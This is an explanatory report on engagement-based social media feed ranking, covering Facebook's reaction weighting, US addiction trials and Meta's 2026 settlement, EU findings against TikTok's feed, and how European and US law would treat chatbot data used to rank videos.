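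An employee soon warned that the emoji weighting could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Data scientists later wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. But tests that August showed the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. As in Kleinberg's model, a feed could do well on the company's main measures while users became less satisfied with it.

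The documents also suggest that the ranking changed what people wrote. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints to the researchers. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". These are self-reports, and some came from people with a reason to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13%. But the field experiments could hardly have detected the effect they describe, because those experiments changed only a few thousand people's feeds.

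Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. This rise is poor evidence of the algorithm's effect, because the period began in autumn 2017, during the clashes over Catalan independence and before the ranking changed.

Facebook reversed parts of the change. In spring 2020, it reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that were likely to draw comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the fix to other subjects. She wrote in a memo after a meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions. Her memo is one person's account of the meeting, but it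 is direct evidence that the company weighed reducing false content against maintaining engagement.

By September 2020, a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's value to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a commentator's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says this had no effect on engagement. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

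Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the staff had claimed only that the change rewarded outrage on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content and that a team was working to limit it.

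### The American trials

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. People who sue over harm to children therefore tend to blame features such as autoplay instead of particular videos.

In one such case, a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Common Dreams'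 *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had reached its own verdict a day before the Los Angeles one.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to one woman's problems. Its verdict doesn't measure the apps' effect on her, because nobody could observe how she would have grown up without them. The jury considered the products' design as a whole and only one user's case, so the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ranking or how many other users the apps have harmed.

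The most relevant document in the American litigation describes a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The school districts suing Meta say the company buried the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, and bad press about the company could have led them to expect to feel better. The study also tested leaving the whole platform rather than changing the feed.

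A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). All 29 also accused it of illegally collecting children's data. The four states alleged that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). The jury was there only to advise the judge, who would have made the final ruling.

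She never made it, because Meta settled on 26 August with more than 50 attorneys general, from 47 states and several territories. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
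- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
- no display of the number of likes
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

GBH (2026) reports that teenagers will also get pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and prompts to turn off autoplay. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will drop to one hour. The court entered the judgment on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land, so the terms took effect the next day. Individuals and schools can still sue (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

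The settlement might eventually produce better evidence than the trial would have. Florida, New Mexico and Texas didn't join it. If Meta applies the new limits only in the other 47 states, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep and mood change in the two groups. Because the limits all take effect together, even a clear difference wouldn't show how much of it was due to the non-personalised feed.

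### The European case against TikTok

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems, and take effective steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can win a case against TikTok by showing that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, without proving that it harmed a particular person.

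The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, including one in July about protecting minors. The February findings, summarised in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), are about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks and disable infinite scroll over time. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

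The November findings are about the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole", here mainly referring to repetition rather than the path towards increasingly extreme material that the term often describes. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and argue that watching hundreds of them in a row can do harm even if each is harmless.

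Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the European Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. It concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. This roughly matches the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which many feeds filled up again once the accounts resumed watching. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

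TikTok's own risk report gives some support to the complaint that the company assessed the problem badly. TikTok accepts there that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when each video follows its rules. It says it breaks up series of similar videos, but doesn't say how many it tolerates. It rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium, partly because of the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, objects that the number of removals can't show whether the feed still repeats videos that TikTok allows.

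TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the death of a 16-year-old, who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had been withholding changes meant to prevent such repetition. Comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repetition and perhaps whether they affected well-being, neither of which can be determined from one death.

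The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Milli's audit suggests that this could reduce unwanted posts, but people might also see fewer posts by their opponents. TikTok can still examine and contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children.

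### A chatbot confession under European law

Suppose Denise lived in Dublin instead of Ohio, and one company ran both her video app and her chatbot. Suppose it also used what she told the chatbot about her debts, and about hiding one from her husband, to choose her videos. Four European laws could apply, and they require very different proof. Meta initially excluded the EU when it began using chats this way.

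**The Digital Markets Act** covers companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Meta, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Google's parent, Alphabet. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service, such as Instagram or YouTube, with data from its other services. Denise's complaint would depend on whether she had a real choice and whether the chatbot is a separate service. The company might argue that a chatbot inside Instagram is part of Instagram. Consent can also be invalid if the alternative is poor. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between paying and accepting adverts based on combined data, without offering an equivalent free service that used less of their data. The Commission decided in 2024 not to designate X's social network, which left chats with Grok outside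 this rule.

**The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** covers companies of any size. Its purpose limitation principle requires a company to collect personal data for a stated purpose and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context, the kind of data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Advice on a loan has little to do with ranking videos, and Denise wrote about her debts in what felt like a private conversation.

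The company could reply that its privacy policy had named feed personalisation as a purpose from the start. It would then need a legal basis for that purpose, such as consent. It might say that personalisation is necessary to provide the service Denise signed up for, but the EU's Court of Justice doubted that argument in a 2023 case about Facebook. The company has to be able to show that it followed the rules, and Denise wouldn't have to show that the videos influenced her. Her main difficulty would be finding out that her chat had affected the ranking.

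The GDPR protects some data more strictly, including data about health, religion, politics and sex life. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. Debt isn't on the list, but if Denise also wrote that worry was keeping her awake, that would probably count as health data. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the stricter protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A record of the insomnia videos Denise watched might therefore count as health data too, if the company used it to infer that she slept badly.

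Regulators are also looking at chats that reach other companies. Rijo reports that Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review of the trackers that the IMDEA team found on chatbot websites.

The Digital Services Act gives Denise a more practical remedy. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. If she chose that version, the company couldn't use her confession to rank her videos. If she kept the default feed, the company could use the confession as far as the other laws allowed, but it would have to explain the main factors in its ranking in plain language. As in the TikTok case, the Commission could act if the company hadn't assessed the risks of using confessions this way. The Act also bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive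 data, but the ban doesn't cover recommended videos.

**The AI Act** requires the most proof. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or the effect, so a regulator wouldn't need to prove intent.

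Denise's debts could count as an economic situation, but a regulator would also have to show that the system exploited her situation, that this materially distorted her behaviour, for instance by leading her to take the loan, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. A few extra videos about debt wouldn't be enough to show this. The experiments so far don't provide the evidence either, because none has compared a feed that uses people's chats with an otherwise identical feed that doesn't.

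### The position in the United States

Denise has much less protection in Ohio, where she actually lives. The United States has no general federal privacy law with a purpose limitation like Europe's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it's hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly says it uses chats to personalise feeds. To call the practice unfair, the commission would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. California has a rule closer to Europe's, under which companies should use personal data in ways people reasonably expect. The Meta settlement doesn't help Denise either, because its limits on use and its feed option are for people under 18.

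State laws on feeds also focus on minors. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", broadly, one that selects posts using information about the user. If Denise had a 15-year-old daughter in California, a feed that used the girl's stored chats would probably fall within that definition, whatever the chats were about. Her lawyers wouldn't have to prove that the feed had addicted or harmed her.

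A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025 but blocked a rule on hiding the number of likes. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. Under the law as passed, platforms must begin checking users' ages on 1 January 2027. New York's attorney general published draft rules for that state's law in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

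New York and California also have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide but requires the three-hour reminders only for users the company knows are minors. It also lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. An early draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that part. Neither law stops a company from using what someone tells a companion chatbot to choose the videos in their feed.
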